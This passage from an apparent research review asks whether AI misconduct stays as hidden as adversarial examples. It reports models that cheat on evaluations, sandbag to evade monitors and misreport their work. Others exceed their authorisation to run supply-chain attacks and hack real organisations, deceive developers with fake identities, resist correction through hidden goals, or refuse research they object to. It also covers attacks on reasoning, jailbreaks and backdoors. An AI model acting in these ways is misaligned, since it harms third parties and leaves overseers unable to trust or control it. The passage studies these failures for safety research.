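Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tried one attack that makes a model think less, and suggested another that would make it think at length about something useless.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller models that anyone can download also benefit from longer reasoning. But when an attacker can read or use the reasoning steps, more reasoning made the models consistently less robust. This could happen because each extra step is another chance to include something harmful. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one step does is 4.9% after 50 steps and 39% after 500. An attacker who can see the steps could then get harmful content even if the final answer is harmless. And if an agent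 can use tools while it reasons, a harmful step may do damage before the agent gives its answer.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to replace adversarial training either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that longer reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. Its explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble things the model saw in training. If so, reasoning will help least with the strangest inputs, which a tester is least likely to have tried.

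### Today's models and the failures that matter

The leading commercial models combine size, safety training, long reasoning and separate filters, so nobody can tell from them how much size alone matters. In the safeguard tests described in the previous section, attacks came to require more effort, but testers were still finding universal jailbreaks.

Attacks have become harder, probably more because of the filters than because of the models themselves. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters, limit the number of attempts and close suspicious accounts. It loses these protections once it lets people download the model, because anyone with a copy can run gradient descent on the inputs or retrain the model to comply. How hard a model is to attack therefore depends on how its developer releases it as well as on how capable it is.

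Premise 1 still describes capable models reasonably well, and nothing here suggests that size alone removes the failures a search can find. But "easy" needs qualifying, because some failures that took minutes to find now take an expert a working day, and a determined attacker may find almost none on certain narrow tasks with clear rules.

Christiano's hope for safety didn't require that, however. In the same 2018 exchange, he said he wanted a model that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way people could never recover from. Such a model could keep well away from anything that might be irreversibly destructive, without having to match human judgement in every close case. A driver who never goes within 10 metres of a cliff doesn't need to know exactly where the edge is. If this is easier to learn than perfect classification, the resource estimates for CIFAR-10 may be much too pessimistic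 as a guide to it.

There is little direct evidence on whether it is easier. Redwood's deliberately overcautious injury filter was a similar attempt and still let a few egregious injuries through, but it was a 2022 model, far less capable than current ones. KataGo's failure is harder to dismiss. It loses a huge group of stones that it could have saved with moves well within its ability, so the mistake is not a close call. A wide margin protects against small errors in locating danger, but KataGo fails to detect the danger at all.

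## Whether failures of conduct stay as hidden as adversarial examples

KataGo's blunder is a failure of skill, since the rest of its play aims at winning. Premise 2 also covers goals and conduct, and premise 3 holds that some failures would be catastrophic in a powerful enough system. Direct evidence on both premises now comes from experiments in which agents learned the wrong aim and from a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked real organisations. Much of this misconduct was frequent enough for ordinary tests to catch, unlike adversarial pixel patterns, which only a search would find. The harder cases are those where the tests left something out or the model could tell it was being tested.

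### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places instead, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

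In every training level, the agent earned the same reward for getting the coin as for going to the right-hand end, so testers could not tell from any number of passes on such levels which aim it had learned.

An agent can also miss the coin because it is incompetent, so the researchers needed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from no goal. They compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through a level. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, and in the other it is a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed pattern without aiming at anything:

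$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each reward function or device seemed beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. An agent that wandered aimlessly would also earn little, but a goal would not explain its path any better than a device would.

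In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless. Collecting keys had become something like a goal in itself, as keeping recorded costs low might for the buying agent. The agent's behaviour in a third game is harder to call a failure, because nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. It had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

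These results support premise 2, because the reward was correct and the agents had the skill to earn it. But the failures were less hidden than adversarial examples, since anyone who thought of moving the coin would have seen the problem almost immediately, without searching for a particular bad position. The problem was also fairly easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, whereas adversarial training has rarely produced so large an improvement from so small a change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then handle coins placed anywhere.

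The failure was harder to correct in one of the mazes, where the agent had learned to go to the top right corner, which always held a piece of cheese. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at varying spots in a small region near the corner, the agents still headed for the corner. They kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The researchers also knew what to vary, because they had set up the misleading correlation themselves. Someone who trains a general assistant has no list of the features that happened to go along with good conduct in the training data. Some of those features are hard to vary even for someone who suspects them. Researchers can easily move a coin, but they need a better grader to separate good answers from ones that only look good to the current grader.

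### Broad effects of narrow training

In CoinRun, people can at least name the two aims that training failed to separate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger kind of generalisation in language models. They trained a model to give insecure code to people who asked for programming help, and it then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends the finding.

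There is good evidence that training a model on one kind of input can change its conduct on very different ones, and the change can be easy to detect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a version of Meta's Llama on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. At that rate, a tester would expect to see a misaligned answer within the first three questions.

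Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways to remove the bad behaviour: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding a statement to the training prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. All three worked on the standard test questions. But when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad training data, the bad behaviour came back and was worse than anything in that data.

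The table shows the results of mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The second version of the test asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as code.

| Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With code formatting, 20% insecure code in training | With code formatting, 90% insecure code in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% at every mix up to 90% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
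| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% at every mix up to 90% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In another experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous. The rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was instead bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

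Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about fishing or the sea, that 8.7% of the answers in those conversations are misaligned, and that all other answers are fine. A tester who sampled conversations at random would need about 34,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer, but only 33 if they thought to ask about fishing. This kind of failure is the closest thing to an adversarial example in the evidence on conduct, because the model passes the usual tests but fails when someone tests the right topic. But because the topic is an everyday one, users having a million conversations a day would get about 87 misaligned answers without anyone trying to cause them.

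Testers may be able to work out where to look. Developers can search their own training data for bad examples and write test questions that resemble them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Neither method would catch every trigger. In some of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, instructions that meant the opposite of those used in training still set off the misconduct.

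Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They also point out that the remedies often reduced misconduct even when the trigger was present, so developers may still want to use them. But any bad examples that slip into a commercial model's training data will also be mixed with many good ones, so the same triggered misconduct could plausibly arise by accident.

Other researchers have put hidden behaviour into models on purpose. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues implanted harmful behaviour that appeared only when a trigger was present, and it survived safety training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, later worked with OpenAI to train the model o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. According to Apollo's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), further training against covert rule-breaking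 largely suppressed this goal, but extra red-teaming still found cases where the model acted on it.

These experiments show that safety training can leave a bad behaviour in place while making it harder to detect. They provide little evidence about how often such behaviour arises, because the researchers introduced it deliberately. The model in the second experiment was also not trained to resist correction, so a model that recognised the correction and acted to preserve its goal might have been harder to fix.

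### When a model can tell that it is being tested

An adversarial example stays hidden because no tester tried that input. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used, could behave well on a task during a test and badly on the same task in use. Trying more tasks would not expose it, because each one would still be part of a test.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it believes it is being tested and otherwise misbehaves with probability $q$. Let $a$ be the chance that it recognises a test as a test, and $b$ the chance that it mistakes real use for a test. It misbehaves at a rate of $(1-a)q$ in tests and $(1-b)q$ in use, so

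$$\frac{\text{rate in use}}{\text{rate in tests}}=\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

If the model recognises 90% of tests and wrongly suspects a test in 10% of real tasks, it misbehaves nine times as often in use as in testing. After 10,000 passes, the upper limit on its failure rate in use would be about 27 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, no number of passes gives any limit. But if it suspects a test equally often in tests and in real tasks, the tests are accurate even if it constantly suspects that it is being tested, because its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real tasks.

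Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to read and apply rules against deception, then gave them 26 tests that differed from the training tasks. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging work, and how often the models wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be evaluating them.

| Model | Covert actions, before and after training | Mentions of being evaluated, before and after |
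|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Further experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being evaluated made it less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. But o3 mentioned being evaluated in only 4.5% of cases, so the recognition it wrote down could explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. The rest must have come from real improvement or from recognition that didn't appear in its written reasoning, and the published figures don't show how much came from each.

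The growth in models' awareness of being tested is more worrying than its present level. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities, mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that developers also have commercial reasons to want models that understand their circumstances. In 2025 this awareness was still unreliable. Apollo Research found that models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly and sometimes misbehaved even after guessing it correctly.

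The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to make tests that models can't recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company in which the model worked as a research assistant and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5 or three Claude models, one of them a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged a small number of cases, but people reviewed some of these and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. Two of the Claude models often refused to help with research they objected to, such as work that would reduce a model's autonomy, but refusals are open and easy to count.

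The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't read that model's reasoning, so the zero is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

The researchers also asked models to tell simulated work from records of the institute's own staff using Claude. On everyday programming tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because they noticed how sensitive the situation was. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion may do less harm than it seems to, because an equally sensitive real task would probably raise it too. In the terms used above, $a$ and $b$ would both be high but roughly equal. This argument is sound only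 if the simulation has no other giveaways, and the researchers expect more capable models to spot tests more easily.

The researchers describe their results as initial evidence and note that they tested a limited set of scenarios and only one route to harm. They also note that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of getting away with it, or in response to a trigger they didn't test.

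Santos-Grueiro distinguishes two reasons why a model might behave differently in tests. It may react to an accidental feature of the test prompts, which is ordinary distribution shift, or it may behave well in order to pass. The two look identical in the test results. More varied and realistic tests should deal with the first, but a model that behaves well in order to pass has a reason to look for new clues that it is being tested whenever testers remove the old ones.

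Researchers learned much of this by reading models' written reasoning, which may become less informative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI had mostly seen Astra do this when instructed to, so the result is evidence of the ability but only weak evidence of an inclination to use it.

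### Misconduct that turned up in ordinary tests

Other results from 2026 are evidence against the idea that bad conduct is hard to find. The AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where models have to find a hidden string by an intended route. All five models it examined sometimes took shortcuts or did things the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates between 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At those rates, a tester needs only 20 to 37 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a model cheat.

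In September the institute reported a more serious failure. During a simulated security task, some of OpenAI's models completed supply-chain attacks, which were outside the task's scope. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

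Nine runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attack, with no need for an unusual input. However, the figure describes the model with OpenAI's standard safeguards against such attacks switched off. The institute considers simulation awareness the main limit on its results. A model that suspects a simulation might behave better to pass the test, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the figure could be too low or too high.

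Earlier that month, however, OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct in OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right. Suppose 999 tasks in 1,000 are ordinary coding, where serious misconduct falls from 2% to 1%, and the remaining one is a security task, where it rises from 6.3% to 29.2%. The overall rate still falls by nearly half. Average-case and worst-case performance differ here too, but the bad cases are a whole category of work rather than a few peculiar inputs. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of these tests and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

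The institute knew roughly what to look for because it had already seen agents misbehave in similar ways. It concluded that records of past incidents help testers a great deal, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains unsolved. Ordinary tests are therefore good evidence about misconduct that resembles past cases, but weaker evidence about new kinds.

Tests can also stop a release. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some, it misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. The model had also become better at finishing long tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the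 plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its limits.

This is a success for testing and a direct counterexample to Arvan's view that safety tests can provide only an illusion. A model that hid its faults well would not have failed so plainly. But OpenAI now has to fix what it found, and training the model until it passes the same tests may only teach it to hide its deception better, which is the danger Gleave described.

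### Incidents without an adversary

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, and nobody had searched for a prompt that would cause it. Hundreds of agents took part, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Digital Trends describes them as escaping the evaluation and reaching outside systems while trying to complete their assignment.

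The incident supports premise 4, because the agents reached a harmful course of action through their own work, without an attacker. But it also makes adversarial examples look like a poor model of the problem, because a classifier behaves very unusually when given an altered image of a panda, whereas these agents were persistently and competently doing what they had been told to do when they crossed a boundary that was in the way.

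The AI Security Institute had a similar incident that month. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed further cases the same day.

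It isn't clear how much of this came from bad aims and how much from bad judgement. The instructions for the institute's challenge named several systems as out of scope, but OpenAI notes that they didn't tell the agents how they could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. An agent that thought it was still attacking a simulation would have been wrong about its situation, which is closer to misreading a picture than to having the wrong goal. Evaluation awareness can therefore fail in a second way, when a model that has learned to expect tests mistakes real targets for simulated ones and does things it would otherwise avoid.

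All these failures came to light during testing, but the testing also caused the harm, because an agent with a live internet connection can affect the outside world while it is being evaluated. Testers can prevent such accidents by confining the agent to a simulation, but that gives it more signs that its surroundings aren't real. They therefore have to trade the safety of a test against how much it reveals, and this trade-off gets worse as agents get better at escaping and at noticing that they are in a simulation. People who test image classifiers don't have this problem, since mislabelling an image during a test does no harm outside it.

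None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so premise 3 still rests on what more capable systems could do. AI systems are quickly getting better at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to break into, with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

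The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave them a better starting position than the institute had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test measured what the models can do when told to attack, not what they would do unasked. But GPT-6 Astra also made unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs. Testers can easily find a failure that common. With these skills, the model could do a lot of damage the first time it made such an attack outside a simulation.
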